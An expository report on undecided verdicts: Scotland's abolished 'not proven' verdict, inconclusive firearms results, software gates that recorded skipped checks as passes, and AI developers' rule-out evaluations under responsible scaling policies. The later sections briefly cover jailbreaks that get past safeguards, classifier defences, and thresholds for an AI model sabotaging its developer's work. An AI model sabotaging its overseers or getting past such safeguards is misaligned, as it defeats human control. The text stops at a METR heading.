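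The largest experiment was the Scottish Government study, run in Glasgow and Edinburgh in 2018. Researchers recruited 969 people who broadly resembled the population eligible for jury service, and 863 of them formed 64 juries. Each jury watched a video of a rape or an assault trial and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half the juries could choose from two verdicts and half from three. The researchers also varied the size of the jury and whether it needed a simple majority or unanimity. Before deliberating, 38% of jurors with two verdicts favoured "guilty", and 28% of those with three did.

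In *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024) combined the results of ten mock trials. The table gives the share of jurors in each trial who chose to convict or, in the negligence case, to find the defendant liable.

| Mock trial | Format | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithson, murder | Written | 9 of 52 (17%) | 5 of 52 (10%) |
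| Smithson, civil negligence | Written | 26 of 52 (50%) | 33 of 52 (63%) |
| Smithson, second homicide | Audio | 6 of 24 (25%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Hope, sexual assault | Written | 27 of 44 (61%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Hope, assault | Written | 24 of 69 (35%) | 16 of 73 (22%) |
| Curley 2019, first homicide | Audio | 27 of 64 (42%) | 14 of 64 (22%) |
| Curley 2019, second homicide | Audio | 15 of 64 (23%) | 12 of 64 (19%) |
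| Scottish Government, rape | Video | 95 of 214 (44%) | 75 of 215 (35%) |
| Scottish Government, assault | Video | 69 of 216 (32%) | 43 of 218 (20%) |
| Curley 2022 | Video | 46 of 78 (59%) | 28 of 79 (35%) |

The conviction rate was lower with three verdicts in nine of the ten trials. The exception was the negligence case against a city council. Overall, the conviction rate fell from 39% to 29%, and Jackson and colleagues estimate that the odds of a conviction were about 40% lower with three verdicts. The estimate depends heavily on the Scottish Government study, which supplied almost half of the 1,778 verdicts. It is also slightly less precise than it looks, because 232 people gave verdicts in two trials and the analysis treated those verdicts as independent.

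The early studies probably missed the effect because they were too small. With 52 jurors in each group, an experiment would detect a fall in convictions from 38% to 28% only about one time in five. In their 2019 study, for example, Curley and colleagues analysed only the first recording each person heard and found no significant change in convictions. When Jackson and colleagues reanalysed the data using the verdicts on both recordings, they found a significant fall in one of the two cases.

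The early researchers were still right that most of the votes for "not proven" come from "not guilty". In the Scottish Government study, half of the jurors with three verdicts favoured "not proven" before deliberating. Support for "guilty" was 10 percentage points lower than among jurors with two verdicts, and support for "not guilty" was 39 points lower. Roughly four in five votes for "not proven" therefore replaced one kind of acquittal with another. However, as the Scottish Government argues in its review of the earlier research, a vote that moves from "guilty" to an acquittal matters much more than one that moves between two acquittals.

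The wording of the verdicts may matter as much as their number. The 2022 study by Curley and colleagues included a third group of jurors who could choose only between "proven" and "not proven". These jurors convicted significantly less often than those choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty", and about as often as those with all three Scottish verdicts. Wording the verdicts in terms of proof may make jurors look harder for weaknesses in the prosecution's case.

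Jurors give individual opinions in these experiments, but courts act on the verdict of the whole jury. Of the 32 juries in the Scottish Government study that had three verdicts available, 4 convicted, 2 returned "not guilty", 24 returned "not proven" and 2 could not agree. Of the 32 with two verdicts, 3 convicted, 24 acquitted and 5 could not agree. With so few convictions, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Lorimer notes in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that juries in the rape trial convicted three times with three verdicts available and once with two. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and Lorimer acknowledges that it may not be statistically significant.

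Lorimer also questions how common such finely balanced trials are in real courts. The researchers deliberately balanced the evidence to encourage discussion of "not proven", and juries with three verdicts available chose it in 24 of their 26 acquittals. In Scottish courts in 2017–18, "not proven" made up 17% of all acquittals and 35% of those in rape and attempted rape cases. The effect on convictions across all real trials is therefore probably smaller than in the experiments.

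### The arguments over abolition

If jurors applied the standard of proof in the same way regardless of the verdicts available, a second label for acquittal would not change the number of convictions. The fall in convictions means that some jurors given two verdicts convict without enough proof, or that some jurors given three acquit despite enough proof. The experiments cannot show which, because a mock trial has no true answer to compare with the verdict. Supporters of "not proven" can therefore describe the fall as fewer wrongful convictions, while opponents can describe it as more guilty people going free.

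*Beyond doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2025) argues for abolishing Scotland's not proven verdict. They say the verdict may acquit guilty people as easily as it protects innocent ones, and that it has served as a reason not to adopt better safeguards in Scots law. They also object that it has no settled meaning. Some jurors may choose it to tell a complainer (the Scottish term for an alleged victim) that they believed the allegation, but complainers do not always understand it that way. It can also leave the accused with a stigma that an acquittal should not carry.

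They also argue that juries use "not proven" as a compromise to end their discussions early. The evidence is mixed. Jurors described it as a compromise in 5 of the 32 mock juries that had the option, and all five returned it. Four other juries returned it without discussing its meaning or consequences. But the Scottish Government study found that juries with three verdicts took as long to decide as those with two and discussed as many points of evidence. If the option often cut discussions short, juries that had it should have taken less time on average.

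The Law Society of Scotland, the professional body for Scottish solicitors, wanted to keep the not proven verdict. In *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the society's criminal law convener calls the verdict a longstanding safeguard against miscarriages of justice. Concern about such miscarriages was stronger in Scotland than it would have been elsewhere because a Scottish jury could convict by a simple majority of eight to seven. The Scottish Government (2024) accepted that moving to two verdicts would probably increase convictions in finely balanced cases.

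The Scottish Parliament voted in September 2025 to abolish the "not proven" verdict and raised the majority required for a conviction to two thirds, or ten votes out of fifteen. The Law Society still considers this too low, because England and Wales require a unanimous or nearly unanimous jury. Rape Crisis Scotland, which had campaigned against the verdict, worried that the new majority would make convictions in rape cases harder to get.

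Both changes took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. Removing "not proven" probably makes convictions more likely, and the higher majority makes them less likely. Comparing jury trials before and after that date can measure only the combined effect. If the conviction rate stays the same, each change may have had little effect, or two large effects may have cancelled out.

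The mock-jury results tentatively suggest that the effects could partly cancel. Under the old Scottish rules, 30% of jurors favoured "guilty" after deliberating. With only two verdicts, this rose to 37% under the same simple majority but was 29% when juries had to be unanimous. No experiment has tested the two-thirds majority, and these figures are jurors' opinions rather than convictions.

Trials without a jury offer a partial way to separate the effects of the changes, because they also lost the "not proven" verdict but are not subject to the new majority. A change in their conviction rate would be easier to attribute to the loss of the third verdict, though it would reflect how judges react to that loss rather than how jurors do. The new law also allows more detailed research into the deliberations of real juries.

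### "Inconclusive" in firearms examination

Researchers who test forensic examiners know the true answers, but they disagree about how to score an undecided response. A firearms examiner compares microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to determine whether they came from the same gun. The examiner can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

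In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) sent 173 examiners test sets made with guns and ammunition chosen to make comparison difficult. Of the 2,842 usable comparisons of bullets from different guns, examiners correctly eliminated 961, wrongly identified 20 and called 1,861 inconclusive. Of the 1,405 comparisons of bullets from the same gun, they correctly identified 1,076, wrongly eliminated 41 and called 288 inconclusive. The error rate depends almost entirely on how the inconclusive results are counted.

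| Inconclusive results | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Leave out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Count as wrong | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) | 329 of 1,405 (23.4%) |

Some researchers instead treat an inconclusive result as an elimination, since neither identifies a match. The error rate is then 0.7% for different guns and 23.4% for the same gun.

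How inconclusive answers are counted matters in court because the US Supreme Court has told judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. The same experiment shows that examiners wrongly link bullets from different guns less than 1% of the time and that they fail to reach the right answer for such bullets about two thirds of the time, so a judge could hear either figure.

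Monson and colleagues, who worked at the FBI Laboratory, argue that inconclusive results are not errors, because an examiner who reports one makes no claim about whether the bullets match. Dirt, damage and hard metal can leave too few marks for anyone to decide, and an examiner forced to choose would be guessing. They also argue that adding inconclusive results to false identifications would hide how many false identifications there were, which matters because only a false identification links a suspect to the wrong gun. Their published rates include inconclusive results in the total but do not count them as errors, which has the same effect as counting them as correct.

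Researchers on the other side reply that a true answer existed and that the technique, rather than the individual examiner, failed to find it. A low error rate can also hide how rarely a technique gives an answer. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, give the example of two techniques for recognising matches. One identifies all 100 matches, while the other identifies 1 and calls 99 inconclusive. If the inconclusive results are left out, both score 100%.

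A third group wants to judge each inconclusive result separately, by asking a panel of experts whether the marks were good enough for a decision. But the panel may be wrong. In a study of palm prints that Monson and colleagues cite, examiners reported a match in 45 cases where the consensus was that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. Under this method an examiner could also be penalized for a correct identification if the panel thought the evidence was too poor to support one.

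*Blind testing in firearms*, which reports on a laboratory's quality programme, takes a middle position. It accepts that an inconclusive result may indicate an error in the process when a definite answer was possible, but says examiners must be free to report one because current methods cannot settle every case, just as a toxicology test cannot detect a drug below a certain concentration. The laboratory requires the first examiner to record the reason for an inconclusive result and a second examiner to check it.

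The dispute is partly about what the error rate should measure. A defendant implicated by an identification needs to know how often identifications are wrong. In the bullet experiment, 20 of the 1,096 identifications were wrong, or 1.8%, however inconclusive results are scored. That figure does depend on the share of true matches, which was about a third here and is unknown in real cases. A police force deciding whether the technique is worth using also needs to know how often examiners reach a definite answer. They did so for only 35% of comparisons between bullets from different guns. Guyll and colleagues recommend publishing the full counts, which lets readers calculate the rate they need.

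### What an inconclusive result suggests

An inconclusive result can be evidence about whether two items match, even though the examiner has not decided either way. In the experiment by Guyll and colleagues, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. They reported inconclusive results for 36% of the pairs from different guns but only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive result would raise the probability that the guns were different to about 85%.

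The strength of this evidence varied with the gun. An inconclusive result multiplied the odds that the marks came from different guns by about 3 for one Beretta model and by about 56 for a HiPoint model, whose marks are easier to match. Guyll and colleagues therefore argue that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence. A jury that treated such a result as no evidence would be unfair to the accused.

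One reason for the imbalance is that examiners apply different standards to the two definite verdicts. They may accept enough matching marks as proof of the same gun, but differing marks are weaker evidence of different guns, because wear or dirt can change the marks a gun leaves. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun on microscopic marks alone, but only 7% of the examiners in the bullet experiment worked under such a policy, so it explains little of the 65% inconclusive rate for different guns. Personal habits probably matter too, since some examiners in the cartridge-case experiment often reported inconclusive results for different guns, while others rarely or never did.

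Examiners can also report how close they came to a decision, using three grades of inconclusive result. In the bullet experiment, they chose the grade closest to an identification for 9.0% of same-gun pairs and 9.4% of different-gun pairs, so this grade is almost no evidence either way. They chose the grade closest to an elimination for 2.6% of same-gun pairs and 26.2% of different-gun pairs, so it is about ten times as likely when the guns are different. If a laboratory reports only "inconclusive", a court cannot tell these two results apart.

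## Case reports of software checks that lost the undecided state

When a forensic report merges three grades of "inconclusive", the court can still see that the examiner did not decide. Software can lose even that information by recording a pass for a check that never ran. Several developers have described how this happened in their own systems.

### A gate that passed in 48 seconds

The release gate in *Silent Success* tested a program that detects particular conditions in stored sensor readings. Two of the gate's test cases checked for false positives, where the program reports an absent condition, and eight checked that its results were consistent. On one run, a database was not ready. Every case that needed it stopped with an error, so neither false-positive case ran and only six of the eight consistency cases did. The gate still passed the build, and took only 48 seconds because much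 of the work never happened.

Two rules produced the pass. The first counted violations among the cases that had returned a result and passed the build if there were none. With no results, the count was zero, so the rule passed the build. The second combined the results into "true", "false" or, if no case had run, "no answer". It blocked the build only if the combined value was "false", so it also passed the build on "no answer".

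Before applying either rule, the gate removed the cases that had failed to run, and it never compared the number that ran with the number that should have. Earlier, the software had waited for one database to be ready but not the other, and the step that loads the test data had turned the resulting error into a warning and carried on. Each step was reasonable by itself, but together they kept the builds passing for about two weeks.

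The developer repaired the gate by adding a third value, "unable to determine", which blocks the build. The gate now calculates the expected number of cases from the case definitions, so the number rises when someone adds a case. The second rule now requires "true", whereas before it accepted anything except "false". These stricter rules apply on the shared build server but not on programmers' own machines, where a missing database is normal.

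The next build failed because only six of the eight consistency cases had run, though builds with the same six had been passing for two weeks. It passed again once all eight ran. The developer also wrote 11 tests of the new decision rule, six of which failed on the old code because it passed runs with no results. *Silent Success* recommends testing every gate with an input that stops all the cases from running, since an input on which everything works cannot reveal this fault.

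The repaired gate checks that the cases run, but it only prints missed detections and does not block the build. Separate work later found a detector that was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points because of a rounding artefact. If it had stopped triggering, the gate would still have passed. A rule requiring the margin to exceed the rounding error would have marked this result as undecided.

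This is one developer's account of an anonymised system that readers cannot inspect. All the system's sensor data came from simulators. The account shows that the gate could not have caught a false positive during those two weeks, but it does not show that a false positive reached users.

### What a recorded pass concealed

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* measures how such a fault affects a gate's ability to catch bad releases. The system studied is an AI agent that builds interactive programs on request. Some checks read the code of each build, and others load it in a browser and test its behavior. The study counts a build as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it did not work, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, went public and drew no complaint.

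The software skips most of the browser checks when it classifies a build as unsafe to probe. Over four runs, it skipped them for 144 of 895 broken builds (16%) but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones, and it recorded every skip as a pass. A check that depends on probing can therefore catch at most about 84% of broken builds.

The skips were themselves good evidence of a fault. The study rates each check by the share of broken builds it flags minus the share of acceptable builds it flags. By that measure, a skip scores about 16 percentage points, higher than 11 of the 13 checks. If one build in ten were broken, about 95% of the skipped builds would be broken. That figure is imprecise because only one acceptable build was skipped, but holding every skipped build for review would clearly have caught many faults while holding up few acceptable builds.

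The record also could not show which checks were useful. Three checks never fired on the sampled builds. Two of these were supposed to detect blank screens, and the detector missed all 90 builds that people had labelled blank in a separate set. Three other checks fired on at least 96% of both broken and acceptable builds. Only two of the 13 checks reliably separated broken builds from acceptable ones after a correction for the number of checks tested.

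Rejections had a similar problem. Among tens of thousands of builds, 32.5% of the AI judge's rejections listed no issue. An engineer cannot tell from such a rejection whether the judge found a fault but did not record it, or rejected the build without a good reason. In the second case, the verdict should probably have been undecided. The study does not report how many of these rejections were wrong.

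### Product failures and blocked tests

A test that runs can also give a wrong result if its evidence comes from the wrong place. Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese company, describe an example in *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* A mechanical arm brought a phone close to a terminal, and the phone was supposed to open a certain page. The software judged the phone from a screenshot of the terminal and passed that step, although the phone still showed its home screen. In another test, the record had an original status of "BLOCKED", a final status of "PASS" and a request for review. A program that read only the final status would have missed the problem.

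The engineers' method first checks whether the evidence belongs to the right device and attempt, and only then whether it shows the required result. It has four undecided labels besides pass and fail. The engineers tried it on 40 test runs with two claims each, such as "the phone shows that the payment succeeded", and compared its labels with human reviewers' labels.

| Reviewers' label | Claims | Method agreed |
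|---|---|---|
| Pass | 27 | 27 |
| Fail | 2 | 2 |
| Blocked device | 44 | 40 |
| Uncertain judge | 7 | 7 |
| Blocked environment | 0 | – |
| Agent failure | 0 | – |

The product failed on 2 of the 29 claims that the reviewers could decide, or 7%. If the test system had recorded every undecided claim as a fail, the failure rate would have risen to 66%, and engineers would have searched the product for faults that were in the test devices. If it had recorded them as passes, the rate would have fallen to 2.5%.

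The method agreed with the reviewers on 95% of claims. Three of its four mistakes were passes on claims the reviewers had labelled as blocked, though one of those labels may be wrong. The trial included only two product failures, so it provides little evidence of how well the method detects them. It provides no evidence about blocked environments or agent failures, since neither occurred.

A second experiment tested why an AI judge wrongly passes claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged 2,304 claims using simulated records in which different transactions shared the same identifiers. It passed 160 of the 1,532 claims that did not deserve a pass. When the researchers told it which records belonged together, it wrongly passed only five. Most of the false passes therefore came from choosing the wrong evidence rather than misreading it. A conventional program made no mistakes, but it used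 the same matching rule that defined the correct answers.

### How common the fault is

None of these reports can show how often gates pass without evidence. *Silent Success* describes eight more cases in which someone drew too strong a conclusion from weak evidence, two of them in public software projects. These came from a search for such cases that did not record how many systems turned out to be sound, and the paper acknowledges that they cannot show whether the fault is widespread or rare. The figures on skipped checks come from one system over a short period, and the four runs may include some of the same builds.

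Case reports may overstate how common the fault is, because people publish the faults they find and seldom report a gate that worked. They may also understate it, because nobody has a reason to investigate a gate that reports a pass, so many cases may never be found. A better estimate would require a random sample of gates, each tested with an input on which no check can run.

### How common tools treat missing results

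GitHub's documentation shows where software could easily lose the undecided state. In 2020, *Introducing the skipped check run and check suite conclusion* announced a separate "skipped" result for checks that never start, which people could previously confuse with cancelled checks. GitHub records this result, but it accepts "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "success" for a required check, so the requirement doesn't distinguish a check that never ran from one that passed.

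This is reasonable when a change does not need the test, but not when GitHub skips a job because an earlier one failed. GitHub advises configuring required jobs to run whether or not earlier ones succeed. CircleCI confirms in *GitHub App Integration* that it now sends GitHub no result for skipped jobs.

GitHub marks a check as "stale" if it has started but not finished after 14 days, under a rule announced in *Automatically marking old incomplete check runs as `stale`* (2020). It treats stale checks much like checks that timed out, so an unfinished check does not eventually count as a pass.

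Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separates a model's failure to answer from a grader's failure to grade. The table is based on UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* and *Custom Scorers* guide.

| What happened | Score | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered wrongly | 0 | Counts |
| The model gave no answer or refused | 0 | Counts |
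| The AI grader's verdict was unreadable | None | Left out and counted as unscored |
| The scoring software failed | None | Left out and recorded as an error |
| The question was outside the scorer's scope | None | Left out of both counts |

This is close to the ownership rule in *Bounded Loops*, under which an agent is responsible for its own missing work but not for a fault in the checker. The average can still mislead. In AISI's example, a model gets one question right and one wrong, the scoring software fails on a third, and the grader's verdict on a fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports 50% accuracy, but the true figure could be from 25% to 75%, depending on the two missing results. By default, a scoring error stops the whole run, so this result appears only if someone has changed that setting.

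Inspect also reports how many samples it scored and how many it did not, but an undecided result can disappear from those counts. If a model answers a question twice, and the grader marks one answer correct and fails to grade the other, the default method gives the question full marks and counts it as scored. Inspect's default conversion also turns any text it does not recognise into zero, so if a team creates its own "undecided" label, that verdict counts as a wrong answer unless the team changes the conversion.

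UK AISI has recently changed several defaults to leave more results undecided. According to its *Changelog*, a panel of AI graders used to return its most common grade and settle ties by the order of the graders. Since September 2026, a panel without a strict majority has left the sample unscored. Suppose two graders agree that 60 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong, and disagree on the other 20. The old rule would have given an accuracy between 60% and 80%, depending on which grader came first. The new rule gives 75%, based on the 80 answers the graders agree on. A team that compares results from before and after the update could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

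The same release stopped counting a garbled grade of "CI" as correct. The grade combines the codes for correct and incorrect. In October, AISI fixed two scorers that gave full marks when the reference answer was effectively empty. *Silent Success* describes a similar fault, in which the software also returned a perfect result when it had nothing to compare.

### Cases where the undecided state survived

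*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) shows what can keep a favourable number from being counted as a pass. The study analysed part of an aircraft wing spar, the beam that carries much of a wing's load. An AI model wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and conventional software calculated the stresses by dividing the part into a mesh of small elements. If a stress changes a lot when the elements get smaller, the calculation has not settled, and a still finer mesh might give a different answer.

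Before the run, Tan set a rule that a stress could pass only if it was below its limit and changed by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. In one part of the spar, the highest relevant stress on the fine mesh was 246.5 megapascals, 53% of the limit of 469. On the medium mesh it had been 182.6, a difference of 25.9% of the fine-mesh value. The software returned "NOT_CONVERGED" for all four stress criteria, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling criteria passed in the same run, with results that were well within the limit and had converged.

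The stress would have had to nearly double again to reach the limit, so the part may well have been strong enough. After recording the verdicts, Tan checked the middle of the same component and found a change of only about 0.2%, which suggests that the unsettled values came from its ends. The rule had excluded an area near the fixed end but not the tip, where the load was applied. Tan could have come closer to a pass by extending the exclusion, but didn't change the rule or the verdicts. Another component remained unsettled even after a similar exclusion.

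Fixing the rule in advance seems to have protected the undecided verdict, but this case was a weak test of that. Tan set the criteria, ran the study and judged the results, and no aircraft's delivery depended on the outcome. A manufacturer with a delivery date would have had more reason to adjust the rule.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) also kept undecided results when it graded the safeguards in 30 public AI agents on a scale from 0 to 7. For 12 agents, the AI judges had not seen the files they needed, so the paper reports a range of levels. The lower end, which is also the headline result, counts the unchecked requirements as failed, and the upper end ignores them. A reader who overlooks the range could therefore still mistake missing evidence for poor engineering.

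The judges' levels depended heavily on which files they received. When the judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when they received different evidence.

### When an old pass should become undecided

The evidence for a correctly recorded pass can later stop applying. Naik and colleagues limit each result to one version of an agent and require a new assessment before anyone reuses a result more than twelve months old. GitHub likewise requires checks to pass on the latest version of a change. It also archives check results after 400 days and then requires a rerun before anyone can merge the change. A rule tied to the version only accounts for changes to the software itself, so it misses changes outside it.

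Fraud detection shows why this matters. A bank may wait days or months to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent, and meanwhile it cannot measure directly how well its detection model is working. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for the evidence available during the wait. It is a weighted average of four measures:

- completeness, the share of recent decisions with a known outcome (20%)
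- freshness, which falls as the latest known outcomes get older (30%)
- reliability, whether the evidence still describes the model's performance correctly (30%)
- representativeness, whether it covers the kinds of transaction the model now handles (20%)

Freshness is e^(−λt), where t is the age of the latest known outcomes and λ sets the rate of decay. For example, if freshness halves every 30 days, it is 25% after 60 days. The formula also reduces the whole score when completeness or reliability is below a minimum, so that good results on the other measures cannot make up for the shortfall.

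Solozobov treats a score of at least 0.8 as sufficient and a score below 0.5 as insufficient. In a simulation based on about 590,000 transactions, the score after 60 days was 0.418 even though the pattern of fraud had not changed. Old evidence alone cannot explain such a low score, because losing all freshness would only reduce a perfect score to 0.7. Missing outcomes probably explain much of the rest. When the relationship between transactions and fraud did change, the score was 0.242.

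Each organisation would need to calibrate the weights and thresholds, and Solozobov does not say what it should do at each score. Chow's rule offers one way to decide. Suppose a system has a 1% probability of being unsafe when it passes, and each week there is a 1% chance that an unnoticed change makes a safe system unsafe. With the costs from the earlier example, deferring has a lower expected cost than passing once the probability reaches 4%, which happens during the fourth week. The pass should then become undecided. The team would also have to decide whether to keep using the system during the recheck.

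Monitoring cannot always show when that point has come. In Solozobov's experiments, software that monitored the incoming transactions and the model's outputs detected every simulated change in the mix of transactions. It missed the change in which transactions looked the same as before but different ones were fraudulent, as can happen when criminals learn to imitate ordinary customers. A bank would therefore get no alarm when its evidence had deteriorated most, but an expiry date on the original pass would still prompt a recheck.

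## AI developers' decisions when a danger could not be ruled out

A bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent, but an AI developer cannot safely test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. Instead, the developer tests the model on easier tasks that an attacker would also have to complete. If the model fails those, it probably can't do the whole job. If it succeeds, the developer learns much less, because a harmless model might succeed too.

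### How a rule-out evaluation works

In a rule-out evaluation, the developer sets a threshold score below the dangerous level of ability. The developer concludes that the danger is absent if a model scores below the threshold, but cannot rule it out if the model scores higher.

Suppose 98% of dangerous models would score above the line, but so would 40% of harmless ones, and the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. A score below the line reduces that chance to about 0.4%, while a score above it raises the chance only to about 21%. Under the thresholds from the earlier example, where passing is best below 4% and failing is best above 60%, the low score justifies a pass, but the high score justifies only an undecided verdict.

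The test also becomes less useful as models improve. If 95% of harmless models scored above the line, a high score would be almost no evidence of danger, and few models would score low enough to pass. Developers call such a test saturated, and they need a harder one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built this reasoning into *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set several capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. To rule out this second ability, the company considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

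Anthropic needed more than a low score to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold. It also had to identify the most likely ways of misusing the model, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without safety training, and forecast whether better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The policy therefore allowed for an undecided outcome and set a default for the interim, which Anthropic acknowledged might last for a substantial period.

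People have disagreed over whether the chosen score is the threshold itself or only a warning line. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that tested a model's autonomy. The company later called a similar score a "yellow line", and some outside readers thought the company had weakened its commitment. An employee replied that the score had always been meant to sit below the level of real danger. The original wording allowed either reading because it defined the threshold by the score but also described the tests as warning signs.

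When a model scores above a set threshold, the developer can start the stricter safeguards, or it can treat the score as a warning and run more tests while keeping the old safeguards. Anthropic chose the second approach for autonomy in October 2024. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" because it no longer believed that autonomous abilities at that level called for the stricter safeguards.

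### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. It had released all its earlier models under the less strict ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them against opportunistic theft.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks related to weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour was also more concerning when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 had also improved, but did not come near the threshold.

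These comparisons suggest that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than earlier models, but not that it had crossed it. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so its verdict on the model was definite at the higher threshold but undecided at the lower one.

Anthropic presented its decision to apply the safeguards as a precaution that let it develop and test them before it needed them. But its own policy required the safeguards if it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. It was still unclear whether the model's abilities made them necessary.

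Anthropic released Claude with conditions while the danger could not be ruled out. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic did not try to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and planned to fix them within days or weeks of finding them.

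Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model against theft. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying a file as large as the model would take long enough for someone to notice. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders in a revision that took effect on 14 May, the same month as the release.

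Users bore some of the burden. Anthropic said some requests would inevitably be blocked by mistake, but it expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It described the extra computing as moderate and gave no figure for either. Organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking only if they already had a relationship with Anthropic and passed its checks, so a new laboratory with a legitimate project might have had to work with the restrictions.

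This undecided verdict had most of the parts of a first-class state. Anthropic gave a reason and an interim default, and the policy made the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for the decision. The company also set a condition for ending it, saying it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But it set no deadline for reaching a conclusion. The policy aimed for tests to be finished within about a month but did not require this, and the annual review it did require covered the safeguards.

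### Later models and policies

Nine months later, the biological question was still open. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Repeating the trial on each new model would probably have led to the same problem.

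Research ability was also becoming harder to rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but said that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The policy would have required a written argument about much the same risks if Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, so the company in effect took one of the main precautions that crossing it would have triggered.

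Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table compares the old version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| What Anthropic cannot establish | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| That a model is well below a danger threshold | Act as though it has crossed the threshold | Describe the evidence and the remaining risk in a public report |
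| That the safeguards are adequate | Restrict the model's release and further training | Report this; two executives decide what to do |
| That catastrophic risk from a highly capable model is contained, when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors | No separate rule | Delay development and release while the lead lasts |

Neither version 3.0 nor the main text of version 3.4 contains the rule about acting as though a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't commit to following all its recommendations on its own, because if a careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace. For the weapons threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

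Doubt still has some effect in Anthropic's new policy, because two of the thresholds can be met without proof of danger. A model reaches the sabotage threshold if it has enough access and ability that it could plausibly cause lasting harm. The threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. However, crossing either threshold no longer blocks a release automatically.

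GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation organisation METR, reviewed an early draft of the new version. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping pace with AI. He also worried that, without yes-or-no thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

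Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to better match the danger it had in mind. A model now has to be able to stand in for scarce human experts, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. A model that was a doubtful case under one definition might therefore be a clear one under the other, even without new evidence.

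The reports that replaced the old rule can include doubts that their headline ratings may not show. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic nevertheless kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

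OpenAI made a decision like the one on Opus 4 in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability and applied the corresponding safeguards, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

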